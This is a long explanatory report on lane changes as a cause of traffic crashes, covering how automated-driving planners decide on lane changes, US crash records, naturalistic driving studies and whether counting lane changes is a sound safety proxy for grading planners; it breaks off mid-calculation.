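# Lane changes as a cause of traffic accidents, and how driving planners can reduce them

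## What a lane change is and how an automated car decides to make one

A lane change is a move from one lane to another with the same direction of travel. Some crashes happen when a vehicle changing lanes enters a space that another vehicle occupies or is about to reach. Automated cars have to change lanes too, and engineers can set their software to do it often or rarely.

Suppose a car is stuck behind a loaded truck climbing a hill at 20 metres per second (72 km/h, about 45 mph). Another car is coming up from behind in the left lane at 30 metres per second and is now 50 metres back. Should the car behind the truck pull out?

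Engineers call the car behind the truck the ego vehicle, the one whose driver or software is under discussion. The fast car is the new follower, because it will be directly behind the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle moves left. The gap is the free distance in the target lane between the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind. If the next car in the left lane is 70 metres in front of the ego vehicle, the new follower is 50 metres behind it, and the ego vehicle is 5 metres long, the gap is 125 metres.

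The 50-metre gap to the new follower is smaller than it sounds, because that car is closing at 10 metres per second. If neither car changed speed once the ego vehicle was in the left lane, they would touch after 5 seconds. This is the time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds and paths. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) credits the measure to Hayward in 1972 and says its main weakness is that the result depends on the assumed motion. It can overstate the danger. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared as it pulls out, it matches the other car's speed in a little under seven seconds, and the other car never comes closer than about 17 metres, even without braking. The measure can also understate the danger. Two cars travelling at exactly the same speed, 3 metres apart, have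 an infinite time to collision, but they could crash if the front car braked briefly.

### The steps, and how each can go wrong

In an automated car, the decision to change lanes is made by the planner, the part of the driving system that chooses the vehicle's manoeuvre, path and speed. The rest of the system supplies it with the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, a route, usually a map, and predictions of what other road users will do next. Planner designs differ a good deal, but the sequence of steps in a lane change varies much less, and two United Nations regulations set it out. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive in place of the human on divided highways, and *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance systems that a human must supervise throughout.

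Regulation No. 157 allows a regular lane change only when there is a reason for it, such as a lane in which the car cannot continue or a slower vehicle to overtake. A mandatory lane change is one that the route or the road requires, such as a merge, an exit or a closed lane. Overtaking a slower vehicle is a discretionary lane change, because it gives the car an advantage but the car could skip it and still follow its route. *Navigate on Autosteer*, a page of Tesla's Model S owner's manual, uses a similar division into "route-based" and "speed-based" lane changes, and the driver can switch off the speed-based kind. A driver who ignores a route-based suggestion may miss the off-ramp, and the car then works out a new route.

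To decide whether there is a reason to change lanes, the planner needs the route, the lane that follows it, the distance left to get into that lane, and the speed of whatever is ahead. Any of this information can be wrong. An old map may show an exit lane on the wrong side. The planner may also treat a line of cars waiting for an exit as one slow vehicle and pull out to pass it when it should have stayed in line.

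The car next chooses a gap in the target lane. *Simulation-based Analysis Of Highway Trajectory Planning Using High-Order Polynomial* (2025) lists the factors in this choice: the distance between the two vehicles in the target lane, their speeds, the ego vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead in the present lane, and the time and distance the lane change will take. *Using Drift Diffusion Model to Analyze Cars' Lane Change Decisions* (2025) describes a common model of human drivers that splits the gap into the space ahead of the ego vehicle and the space behind it. The driver accepts the gap only if both parts exceed a critical size, which varies from driver to driver.

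A planner cannot judge a gap well from distance alone. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a set of more than 3,000 natural lane changes in which the median gap that drivers accepted was only about 8 metres, and the accepted gap depended strongly on relative speed. Small errors in measuring speed also grow into large errors in predicted position. If the planner is wrong by 2 metres per second about the speed of the car it would move in front of, its estimate of that car's position five seconds later is off by 10 metres.

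In the safety check, the planner predicts whether the chosen gap will still be there and whether anyone will have to brake hard to keep it open. Under Regulation No. 157, the car may not start a lane change that would force an approaching vehicle to slow unreasonably. The regulation also covers cars two lanes over, which may be about to move into the same space from the other side, so the planner has to judge their indicators and movement as well.

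Fitch, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of Lane-Change Crashes and Near-Crashes*, define two areas of the adjacent lane that drivers should monitor. The proximity zone runs from just ahead of the front bumper to 30 feet (9 metres) behind the rear bumper and includes the blind spot. The fast approach zone continues from there to 162 feet (about 49 metres). Fixed zones are a poor guide when the closing speed is high, as in the truck example, where the new follower is at 50 metres, just outside both zones.

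The check can fail because the sensors missed something. The *Autosteer* page of Tesla's manual warns that dirty cameras, rain and faded lane markings can all affect performance. The check can also fail when the sensors work perfectly, because the driver behind in the new lane may speed up to close the gap. *Safe Autonomous Lane Changing* (Lu, Lin and Tian, 2025) gives this as a reason why changing lanes is harder than staying in one, because the car leaves a corridor known to be safe for a space that other drivers may want, and has to infer what they intend. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety margins of three commercially available cars on a Tennessee interstate, and all three made lane changes that caused the car behind to slow down.

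The car then signals. Regulation No. 171 normally requires the indicator to be on for at least 3 seconds before the tyres cross the line. In that time the fast car in the example closes 30 metres of the 50-metre gap, so a lane change that looked safe when the indicator came on may no longer be safe when the tyres reach the line. The planner therefore has to check the positions it predicts for the moment of crossing, and keep checking while it waits. Other drivers may also miss the signal or respond to it by closing the gap.

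The car then moves sideways. Under the regulations, the manoeuvre itself starts when the outer edge of the front tyre crosses the marking and ends when the rear wheels are fully across. Throughout, the car must locate the lane lines accurately and keep track of nearby road users. In the near-crashes that Fitch and colleagues studied, drivers making a planned move to the left took an average of 1.5 seconds from the first steering input to cross into the next lane, and came closest to the other car at 2.3 seconds. That left about 0.8 seconds between crossing and closest approach to notice the other car and react.

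The last step is to complete the lane change or abort it. Regulation No. 157 lets the car abort partway and steer back if traffic allows, and requires that it end up in a single lane. The car should not start a lane change if it predicts that it will have to stop halfway, because a queue ahead could leave it stopped across two lanes. Tesla's Auto Lane Change returns the car to its original lane if the cameras have not found the far marking of the target lane by the middle of the move. However, aborting requires a second sideways move, and the car that was following the ego vehicle may already have moved up behind the truck.

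In the truck example, the ego vehicle should probably wait. The fast car will be past in about five seconds, and the ego vehicle can then pull out behind it with very little delay.

### Drifting and swerving

Vehicles also cross lane lines without this planning. A drift is an unintended crossing, by a sleepy driver or a steering system that has lost track of the markings, so nobody has chosen a gap or signalled. A swerve is a sudden move to avoid a hazard. Regulation No. 157 treats both separately from lane changes. It prohibits the system from crossing a marking unintentionally and classes an "evasive lane crossing" as an emergency manoeuvre.

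Researchers differ on which movements count as lane changes. Fitch and colleagues include swerves, which they call "unexpected lane changes" and distinguish from planned ones. The definition affects any count of lane-change crashes. Making fewer discretionary lane changes will not stop a car from drifting out of its lane, and swerving less may cause it to hit an obstacle ahead.

### Why evaluators count something other than crashes

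Crashes are rare, which makes it hard to tell which of two planners is safer by driving both and counting the crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives rates of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, based on US government figures.

A rough calculation shows what this means for a test. Suppose one planner crashes 2.1 times per million miles and another crashes a fifth less often, 1.68 times. Crash counts vary by chance, with a spread of about the square root of the expected number. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each planner must drive about

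7.84 × (2.1 + 1.68) / (2.1 − 1.68)² ≈ 168 million miles.

Lane-change crashes are only a part of the total. A comparison confined to them needs more miles still, in inverse proportion to their share.

Even the largest driverless fleets need many miles before their crash rates can be compared reliably with those of human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo. The company's overall rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers, but in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reached statistical significance for injury and airbag crashes with more than 5.4 million miles. A typical human driver would have had only about 1.2 serious or fatal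 crashes over those miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). An average human driver would therefore have a 30 percent chance of having none. Comparing crashes by type takes still more driving. The analysis described in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which sorted Waymo's crashes into eleven groups, used 56.7 million miles.

Few research groups have a fleet, and a developer may want to compare several versions of a planner in one week. Crashes are too rare to count in these cases, so evaluators measure a safety proxy instead, such as near-crashes (events in which only rapid braking, steering or accelerating avoided a crash) or low times to collision. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) arranges such events in a hierarchy from interaction to conflict to near-miss. To turn a count of these events into a rate, evaluators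 divide it by exposure, the amount of an activity, such as miles driven or lane changes made, over which they counted.

A proxy is useful only to the extent that it tracks crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which examines hard braking, treats this as the central issue for every such measure. Even time to collision, one of the oldest and most widely used, has an uncertain link to crashes. Research cited in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance* found that rear-end near-crashes during lane changes cluster where time to collision is below 2 seconds. But *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that a great many events below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that the correlation with crash counts varies with the context and the threshold. It concludes that such measures can rank events by severity but are unreliable for estimating absolute risk.

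Lane-change frequency, the number of lane changes per distance or per trip, is a cruder proxy than either. Time to collision at least measures how close two vehicles came to touching, whereas lane-change frequency counts a move into an empty lane the same as a cut-in 5 metres ahead of a speeding van. It is appealing because any simulator can report it and the argument for using it is simple.

### The argument for changing lanes less

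The argument has three steps:

1. Lane changes lead to crashes.
2. Fewer lane changes therefore mean fewer crashes.
3. So planners should change lanes less, and evaluators may grade them on it.

Abtahi and Azim (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Approaches to Enhance Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that each lane change adds uncertainty, because sensors have limits and other drivers are unpredictable, so a car that makes fewer of them reduces its overall risk. For example, if a car could gain 3 km/h by moving to an emptier lane on the left, they would keep it in its current lane. They propose an algorithm to delay lane changes that aren't needed for safety, and they report drops in both lane changes and collisions.

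There is something right about this. A car that stays in its lane cannot sideswipe the car in the next one, and 3 km/h is a poor return for any added risk. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what else changes when the count goes down. A car's expected crashes on a trip are roughly

n × p + s,

where n is the number of lane changes, p is the average chance that one of them ends in a crash, and s is the expected number of crashes that have nothing to do with the car's own lane changes. Lowering n lowers the total if p and s stay where they are.

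Making fewer lane changes may not reduce accidents. A planner can lower its count by skipping easy changes into an empty lane, but these carry little risk, so the total risk hardly falls. It can also delay a mandatory change until the exit is close and the remaining gaps are poor, which raises p, the crash risk per lane change. Staying in lane has risks too, such as a truck ahead braking hard, and these are part of s, the risk from the rest of driving. The usual argument for fewer lane changes assumes that these effects are small, but their size has to be measured.

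Grading planners by the number of lane changes they make adds another difficulty, because the count includes both discretionary and mandatory changes. A car's score improves by the same amount whether it stays behind a slow truck to the top of a hill, losing about a minute, or stays in the left lane and misses its exit.

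## US crash records: how many crashes involve a lane change

The argument for changing lanes less starts from the fact that lane changes lead to crashes. Published estimates of their share of all US crashes range from about 4 to 10 percent, mostly because researchers disagree about which crashes to count.

*Analysis of Lane Change Crashes* (Sen, Smith and Najm, 2003) counts 539,000 lane-change crashes in 1999, about 9 percent of the 6.3 million crashes that police reported that year. Only 207,000 of them began with a driver deliberately moving from one lane to the next. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, carried out the study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency.

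### What went into the 539,000

The data came from the General Estimates System, a national sample of police reports. Each year trained staff selected and coded about 55,000 reports from some 400 police agencies. Each sampled crash represented more than a hundred real ones on average, so totals from the sample have a margin of error. The estimate of 539,000 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 470,000 to 608,000, or roughly 7.5 to 9.7 percent of all crashes.

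Sen and colleagues counted a crash if two vehicles began on parallel paths in the same direction and one then encroached on the other's path. The encroachment had to be the event that set off the crash, so they excluded crashes in which a driver lost control on a wet road and slid into the next lane, or swerved around a pedestrian. They also left out crashes with three or more vehicles, because a few codes are not enough to reconstruct them, and crashes where they couldn't tell whether the vehicles had been heading the same way. They regard the result as a lower bound.

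The definition also covers many crashes that involve no lane change in the ordinary sense. The table lists the crash types, starting with those closest to an ordinary lane change. The last column gives the running total as a share of the 6,279,000 crashes in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 1999*.

| What happened | Crashes in 1999 | Share of the 539,000 | Running total as a share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
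| Intentional lane change | 207,000 | 38.4% | 3.3% |
| Merging | 19,000 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Passing | 27,000 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Drifting | 62,000 | 11.5% | 5.0% |
| Leaving a parked position | 25,000 | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Turning at a junction | 89,000 | 16.4% | 6.8% |
| One vehicle turning, the other passing | 46,000 | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Other and unknown | 64,000 | 11.9% | 8.6% |

In a turning crash, a driver in the left lane typically turns right across a car in the right lane. About a quarter of these crashes happened at driveways. The 46,000 crashes that combine passing and turning involve a driver going around a vehicle that is about to turn. At least 59 percent of them happened on roads with one lane in each direction, so the passing driver had no second lane to move into. A car heading just an eighth of a degree off line drifts about 3 feet to one side in a quarter of a mile.

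A planner that makes fewer discretionary lane changes could reduce the crashes in only two of these rows, intentional lane changes and passing. These accounted for 234,000 crashes in 1999, or 3.7 percent of the total. Even that figure is too high, because some of the lane changes will have been mandatory. Nearly 30 percent of the intentional lane-change crashes happened at or near an intersection, where drivers often need a particular lane. The codes don't record the driver's reason for a movement, and they aren't fully reliable about the movement itself. Only 21 percent of the merging crashes took place on ramps, and 37 percent were nowhere near a junction, which Sen and colleagues found hard to explain.

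Usually only one of the two vehicles was changing lanes. The other driver was going straight and could not have avoided the crash by changing lanes less often. Sen and colleagues report that 12.1 million vehicles were in crashes in 1999, so the 207,000 whose drivers changed lanes intentionally were about 1.7 percent of them. This is a minimum, given what the definition leaves out, but it is far below 9 percent.

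Where the records include a speed limit, about 68 percent of the intentional lane-change crashes happened on roads with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h) or less. This doesn't mean lane changes are riskier on those roads, since nobody knows how many lane changes drivers made on each kind of road. Police records don't include lane changes that ended safely, so estimating the risk of a single lane change requires other data, such as video of ordinary driving.

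### Injuries and large trucks

Lane-change crashes are usually mild. Sen and colleagues put the share that involve an injury at 14 percent, while the share for all police-reported crashes in 1999 was about 33 percent. One reason, according to *Lane Change*, a guide from the international road-safety charity iRAP, is that the two vehicles tend to be moving at similar speeds.

Someone was injured in 14 percent of the crashes, and 7.9 percent of the vehicles had an injured person aboard. These figures are compatible if usually only one of the two vehicles in a crash did. For another 6.3 percent of vehicles, it is unknown whether anyone was injured. The unknown share was 12 percent among vehicles that changed lanes, probably because about the same share of their drivers left the scene.

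Sen and colleagues found 449 fatal lane-change crashes, less than 0.1 percent of the lane-change crashes they counted. Even on the wide definition, lane-change crashes were 9 percent of all crashes but only about 1.2 percent of the 37,043 fatal crashes nationwide that year. The figure of 449 is imprecise, since the sample's standard error on an estimate of 1,000 is 400. Excluding loss-of-control crashes and pile-ups probably also removed some of the worst crashes.

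Lane-change crashes can be much more severe when the vehicles differ in size, according to iRAP, and large trucks appear often in the records. In 10.2 percent of the intentional lane-change crashes, a truck changed lanes and hit a light vehicle going straight. In 4.7 percent, a light vehicle moved into the path of a truck. Sen and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of trucks, which makes them more likely to hit something beside them as they move over. In turning crashes, the split was about 10 percent versus 1 percent, because trucks swing wide, especially to the right.

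Merging is the exception. Trucks were in 42 percent of merging crashes, but in most of those a light vehicle was trying to join the main road and the truck was already on it. A truck's large blind spot can't explain these crashes, and Sen and colleagues had no ready explanation. Perhaps a loaded truck is slow to brake or move over for a merging car, though this can't be tested with the crash codes. None of these percentages account for how far trucks drive or how often they change lanes, so they don't show that a truck's lane change is riskier than a car's.

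### Where 4 percent and 10 percent come from

In a report on how drivers change lanes and where they look, NHTSA puts the share of US crashes that involve a lane change at 4 to 10 percent, citing four studies from 1994 to 2001. The low end fits a 1994 count by Wang and Knipling, which Sen and colleagues review. Wang and Knipling counted only lane changes and merges, not passing, turning, drifting or leaving a parking space. They found 233,000 angle and sideswipe crashes, plus 11,000 in which the vehicle that changed lanes was hit from behind. Those 244,000 crashes would be 3.9 percent of the 1999 total.

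Sen and colleagues counted 226,000 crashes when they included only lane changes and merges. The two studies used data several years apart, yet their counts were within 10 percent of each other, so the rise from 4 to 9 percent comes almost entirely from adding turns, drifts and other movements rather than from worse driving. The highest estimate, about 10 percent, comes from *Feasibility of Modeling Lane-Change Performance* (Smith, Glassco and colleagues, 2003), which used the same 1999 data.

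A third count, made in 1994 by a team at the engineering company TRW, falls between the other two. It includes 203,000 lane-change crashes, 49,000 drifting crashes, 22,000 crashes involving a vehicle leaving a parking space and 27,000 rear-end crashes during lane changes. These add up to 301,000, or 4.8 percent of the 1999 total.

Sen and colleagues counted only about 5,000 rear-end lane-change crashes. If the ego vehicle in the earlier example pulls out from behind the truck and the fast car hits it from behind, both vehicles are in the same lane at impact, so a police report may describe an ordinary rear-end crash. Sen and colleagues dropped cases in which both vehicles seemed to have started in the same lane, because they could not tell real lane-change crashes from miscoded rear-end ones. They believe this explains part of the gap with TRW. The missing crashes would add less than half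 a percentage point to the share, but they include crashes in which a driver misjudges a fast-approaching car, so the records probably understate how often that happens.

### Newer figures

Newer totals are difficult to compare with those from 1999 because NHTSA replaced the General Estimates System in 2016 with a redesigned sample, and its *Traffic Safety Facts* warns that estimates from the two are not comparable. The number of crashes has changed little. *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* gives 6,138,359 police-reported crashes, of which 37,654 were fatal. If the 1999 shares still held, about 203,000 crashes involving an intentional lane change would have occurred in 2023, or 527,000 on the widest definition. These estimates could be well off because they rely on old shares.

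For NHTSA's *The National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), researchers went to the scene of 5,470 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007. They included only crashes where an ambulance had come and at least one light vehicle needed towing, so minor sideswipes are mostly missing. For each crash, they identified the vehicle with the "critical reason", the last failure before the crash became imminent, and recorded what that vehicle had been doing just beforehand. It was changing lanes in 2.1 percent of crashes, passing in 1.0 percent and merging in 0.3 percent.

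The same researchers also recorded the event that made each crash unavoidable, which in 10.9 percent of crashes was a vehicle going over the lane line. The share is therefore 2 percent when crashes are counted by what the driver was doing and 11 percent when they are counted by where the vehicle went. Most of the difference is presumably drifting. NHTSA advises against comparing this survey with its police-report sample because the survey had much stricter rules for including crashes.

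State records can use another definition. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Crash Contributing Factors 2023* (2025) sorts crashes by the factors that the officer judged to have contributed, such as passing in a no-passing lane. The 1999 data would count both a careful lane change that ended in a crash and a reckless one, but Texas might list them under different headings, or under none.

### What "cause" could mean here

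A lane change caused each of the 207,000 intentional lane-change crashes in the sense that the crash would not have happened if the driver had stayed in lane. This is true by definition and doesn't help much in preventing them. The driver may also have failed to see a visible car or misjudged its speed. Whether the remedy is fewer lane changes or better ones depends on which of these went wrong.

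Police codes suggest that the driver changing lanes contributes to the crash more often than the driver going straight. Sen and colleagues identified a contributing factor for 65 percent of drivers changing lanes, against about 7 percent of those going straight. Distraction was the most common factor, recorded for 26 percent of the lane changers. Speeding or reckless driving accounted for 0.4 percent and alcohol or drugs for 1.7 percent.

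The figure for speeding is probably too low. Sen and colleagues gave each driver only the first factor that applied from a fixed list, and speeding came fifth, so a distracted driver who was also speeding counts as distracted. The figure for distraction is probably too low as well, because police reports rarely mention inattention. About 35 percent of the lane changers had no identifiable factor.

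In 1994, Chovan, Tijerina and colleagues read the case files of a small sample of lane-change crashes. In most cases the driver changing lanes had not seen the other vehicle before impact, and in a majority neither driver tried to avoid the crash. In about 90 percent the two vehicles were moving at nearly the same speed, and in the rest one was approaching fast. A later synthesis for NHTSA similarly ranked failure to see the other vehicle first among the causes and misjudging its speed or the gap second. NHTSA's report on lane changes and eye glances cites an estimate that 75 percent of lane-change and merge crashes involve a driver who failed to recognise the danger.

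The 1999 mix of causes comes from human drivers, who have to turn their heads to check for a vehicle alongside. An automated car with sensors on all sides has less trouble noticing that vehicle, and its lane-change crashes may come more from wrongly predicting what other cars will do than from missing them. The 1999 mix is therefore a poor guide to the mistakes a planner will make.

### Warning drivers about the car beside them

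If most of these crashes happen because the driver didn't see the other car, warning the driver should prevent many of them, without anyone having to give up changing lanes. Blind-spot monitoring uses sensors to detect vehicles beside and just behind the car and warns the driver, often with a light in the side mirror.

*Effects of blind spot monitoring systems on police-reported lane-change crashes* (Cicchino, 2018) compared cars that had blind spot monitoring with cars of the same models that did not, which was possible because the system was optional. It used police-reported crashes in 26 states from 2009 to 2015, and Poisson regression to adjust for other things that affect crash risk. Cars with the system had 14 percent fewer lane-change crashes per insured vehicle year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 24 percent, so the effect is probably real but could be very small.

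Lane-change crashes with injuries were 23 percent lower. That result was not statistically significant, but it went in the expected direction for five of the six manufacturers, according to IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble*. Buyers who pay extra for a safety system may also be more careful drivers, and the adjustments may not have fully accounted for this.

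The rates are per insured vehicle year, so they combine how often people changed lanes with how risky each change was (n × p in the previous section's formula), and the study cannot separate the two. The light may have made each lane change safer. It may also have discouraged some lane changes, so that part of the benefit came from making fewer of them. Or drivers may have relied on the light and changed lanes more often, in which case the risk per lane change fell by more than 14 percent.

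If three quarters of lane-change crashes really involve a failure to recognise the danger, the 14 percent drop means the system prevented fewer than one in five of those. The system may not have covered the area where the other car was, or may have detected a fast-approaching car too late. Cicchino's explanation on the IIHS page is that "it's still up to the driver to pay attention to that information". Some drivers will have ignored the light or switched the system off.

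Systems that act without waiting for the driver seem to do better. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, a data-sharing project with carmakers, reports that automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes itself, was associated with 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. The comparison is loose because this is a different study of a different kind of crash.

IIHS estimates that about 50,000 police-reported crashes a year would be prevented if every passenger vehicle had blind-spot monitoring as good as the systems in the study. If that is 14 percent of lane-change crashes, it implies about 350,000 such crashes a year without the systems, which is between the narrow and wide counts for 1999. Some of these crashes are probably being prevented already, because more than half of new vehicles now have blind-spot warning, according to MITRE, the non-profit organisation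 that runs the data-sharing project. MITRE's figure is based on sales of model years 2015 to 2023. But even if half of all cars on the road had the warning, a 14 percent effect would reduce lane-change crashes by only about 7 percent.

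## Filmed commuters: how often an ordinary lane change goes wrong

In two studies in the early 2000s, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute put cameras and radar in cars and recorded people driving as usual, with nobody from the project on board. The recordings included the many lane changes that never appear in police reports.

Lee, Olsen and Wierwille (2004), in *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes*, followed 16 commuters in southwestern Virginia. Half drove to work on an interstate and half on US highways, most of which had two lanes in each direction. Each commuter drove a sedan for ten working days and an SUV for another ten. Over 23,949 miles they made 8,667 lane changes, or 0.36 per mile, and had no crashes.

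The count is a little low because Lee and colleagues recorded each quick pass and each multi-lane move as one lane change. There were 1,071 quick passes, in which a driver pulled out, passed someone and pulled back in within 45 seconds, and 289 moves across several lanes at once. Counting each lane change separately gives at least 10,000, or about 0.42 per mile.

The absence of crashes is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the true crash rate were 1 in 2,900 lane changes, a sample of this size would still have about a 5 percent chance of containing no crashes. The data on why the commuters changed lanes and how close they came to other vehicles are more useful.

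### Why people changed lanes, and who was beside them

The last column of the table shows how many lane changes began with another vehicle in the target lane, either beside the car or within 30 feet (9 metres) behind it.

| Reason | Lane changes | Share of all | Vehicle already alongside or close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow vehicle ahead | 3,228 | 37.2% | 176 (5.5%) |
| Exiting, or preparing to exit | 2,018 | 23.3% | 51 (2.5%) |
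| Returning to the preferred lane | 1,549 | 17.9% | 37 (2.4%) |
| Entering the road | 680 | 7.8% | 9 (1.3%) |
| Vehicle behind tailgating or approaching fast | 353 | 4.1% | 13 (3.7%) |
| Making room for a merging vehicle | 226 | 2.6% | 6 (2.7%) |
| Lane ending | 201 | 2.3% | 3 (1.5%) |
| Everything else | 412 | 4.8% | 4 (1.0%) |

Lane changes for exits, entries and ending lanes are mandatory, and they made up a third of the total. Changes to overtake a slow vehicle or to return afterward made up 55 percent, so a planner that never overtook could avoid roughly that share at most. Drivers overtaking a slow vehicle were also about two and a half times as likely to start with another vehicle alongside as drivers making a mandatory change.

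Lee and colleagues rated every lane change on two scales. The severity scale measures how badly the driver cut off someone in the target lane. For ratings 1 to 5, the analyst looked at the moment the car began to move sideways:

- 1: the target lane was empty, or the nearest vehicle behind needed more than 5 seconds to come within 30 feet
- 2: it needed 3 to 5 seconds
- 3: it needed 1 to 3 seconds
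- 4: it needed less than 1 second
- 5: a vehicle was already alongside or within 30 feet behind
- 6: someone had to take emergency action to avoid a collision
- 7: the vehicles touched

The urgency scale describes the lane the driver was leaving. It depends mainly on the time to collision with the vehicle ahead or a tailgater behind. A rating of 1 means more than 5.5 seconds, 2 means 3 to 5.5 seconds, and 3 means 3 seconds or less. A rating of 4 means a crash, or a sudden manoeuvre to avoid one.

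Both ratings were 1 in 91 percent of the lane changes, but a lane change with those ratings could still be a poor idea. In the first section's example of the car stuck behind a truck, pulling out would presumably score 1 on both scales, because the fast car in the next lane is just beyond the distance that the severity scale considers and the ego vehicle is not closing on the truck.

A lane change rated 5 can also be harmless. A car that the driver has just overtaken, 25 feet behind and falling back, scores 5. A car 100 feet behind and closing at 30 mph would be much more worrying, but it scores only 3, because it needs about 1.6 seconds to come within 30 feet. The ratings also leave out most quick returns after a pass, because Lee and colleagues rated only the first lane change of a pass completed within 45 seconds. They reasoned that the driver already knew where the overtaken vehicle was.

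Five lane changes scored 6 and none scored 7. Three of the five were unintended drifts. In the fourth, the driver was avoiding an obstacle or rough road, and in the fifth, a driver entering the road broke off the attempt. None of the 3,228 lane changes to get past a slow vehicle required emergency action. Five events are too few to show which reasons for changing lanes are most dangerous, but a rule against overtaking would not have prevented any of them.

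Drivers often changed lanes without signalling. In a sample of 500 lane changes, weighted towards the riskier ones, they used the indicator 44 percent of the time, and one driver never used it. *Modeling Slow Lead Vehicle Lane Changing* (Olsen, 2003) examined a smaller sample from the same commuters, limited to lane changes behind a slow vehicle, and found that drivers signalled 64 percent of the time. When these drivers did not signal, other vehicles were nearby 70 percent of the time, so they were not skipping the signal only on empty roads.

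### Three crashes and 132 near-crashes

The second study, the 100-Car Study, was much larger. It covered 241 people driving about 100 cars around Washington, DC, for 12 to 13 months, a total of about 2 million miles. Software picked out moments such as hard braking, and reviewers watched more than 110,000 of them to find 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Fitch and colleagues then selected the 3 crashes and 132 near-crashes that involved a lane change.

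In 51 of the near-crashes, the filmed driver made a planned lane change and almost hit another vehicle. In 49, another driver changed lanes and almost hit the filmed car. In the other 32, the filmed driver swerved into the next lane to avoid something ahead.

All three crashes happened at 30 mph or less and began with the filmed driver going around slower or stopped traffic on the right. One driver, in stop-and-go traffic, tried to fit between a stopped vehicle and a parked one and hit the parked one. Another was passing a car waiting to turn left when its driver gave up on the turn and pulled back to the right. The third, holding a phone in one hand, was overtaking slow traffic when a car moved right to reach an exit. The filmed driver steered away and hit a snowbank without touching the other car.

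Fitch and colleagues note that 3 of 69 crashes is 4 percent, in line with older estimates of 4 to 10 percent. This is weak support, because a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from less than one to almost nine crashes, or about 1 to 13 percent of the 69.

Lane changes were involved in 17 percent of the near-crashes, a much larger share than for crashes. Fitch and colleagues take this as a sign that lane-change crashes could become more common as roads fill up. The difference may instead arise because these conflicts are easier to escape than most. When another vehicle was about to enter their lane, drivers were nearly always looking ahead, and most braked, steered away or did both. If lane-change conflicts are easier to escape, an evaluator who uses near-crashes as a safety proxy will overstate the danger of lane changes relative to, say, running off the road.

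Fitch and colleagues also excluded cases in which a driver completed a lane change and then nearly ran into the vehicle ahead in the new lane. They reason that the same thing would have happened if the driver had been in that lane all along. This is fair when the driver has settled in at a normal distance, but less convincing when the driver has just squeezed into a short gap, because the lane change is then the reason the car ahead is so close.

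### Mirrors, and the two seconds after the car starts to move

Many drivers in the 51 near-crashes during planned lane changes had not looked properly. Of 24 who moved left, 4 did not check the left mirror, left window or centre mirror in the 8 seconds before they began to move. Of 22 who moved right, 8 made none of the equivalent checks. Some had recently been in the lane they were returning to and may have assumed it was still empty.

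But most of the near-crash drivers did look at least once. They may have looked too early, or seen the other car and misjudged its speed. Drivers whose lane changes went well didn't check the side mirror much more often. In the last 3 seconds before moving left, 46 percent of the near-crash drivers looked in the left mirror, compared with 52 percent of the commuters in the earlier study. The gap was larger for the centre mirror, at 17 versus 52 percent. The comparison is rough because the commuters drove on more rural roads and the 52 percent figures come from the sample weighted towards riskier lane changes.

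Signals did not prevent these conflicts either. The drivers signalled in 85 percent of the near-crashes on the left and 72 percent of those on the right, far more often than the commuters did. However, some of these drivers signalled only after they had started to move.

In planned moves to the left, the closest approach came an average of 2.3 seconds after the driver began to move over. In moves to the right, it came after 1.9 seconds. When another vehicle moved into the filmed car's lane, the average was 2.1 seconds if the vehicle was moving left and 2.2 seconds if it was moving right. The filmed driver took an average of 1.1 seconds to reach the brake in the first case and 1.7 seconds in the second. The driver therefore had about one second to brake when the vehicle was moving left, and half a second when it was moving right.

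An automated car that misjudges the gap has the same two seconds to detect the error and steer back. Otherwise it must rely on the human driver behind it, who will need most of that time to react.

### Lane changes that prevent crashes

In 21 of the 32 swerves the vehicle ahead was slowing, and in the other 11 a vehicle had pulled out from a side road or junction. Drivers who swerved checked their surroundings even less than those making planned lane changes. A third of those who swerved left and 43 percent of those who swerved right had not looked at the relevant mirrors or window in the previous 8 seconds. Eight of the 32 nearly hit a vehicle in the next lane.

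In the other 24 cases, the next lane had room and the driver avoided the hazard. Some of these drivers might have avoided it by braking alone, but the recordings don't show which. Fitch and colleagues blame the swerving driver for following too closely, so a longer following distance would have prevented some of the swerves as well as the crashes. Still, a car that stayed in its lane would have hit something in at least a few of these cases.

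The commuters also made gentler lane changes for safety. They moved over 353 times because a vehicle was tailgating or coming up fast, 226 times for a merging vehicle, and 24 times to avoid an obstacle or a rough surface. Together these were 7 percent of all lane changes. Nobody measured how many conflicts they prevented, but an evaluator who counts every lane change against a planner would penalise these too.

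### The risk of one lane change

The commuters' rate can be combined with the 1999 crash totals in the previous section. Americans drove about 2.7 trillion miles that year. At 0.36 lane changes per mile, they made

0.36 × 2.7 trillion ≈ 970 billion lane changes.

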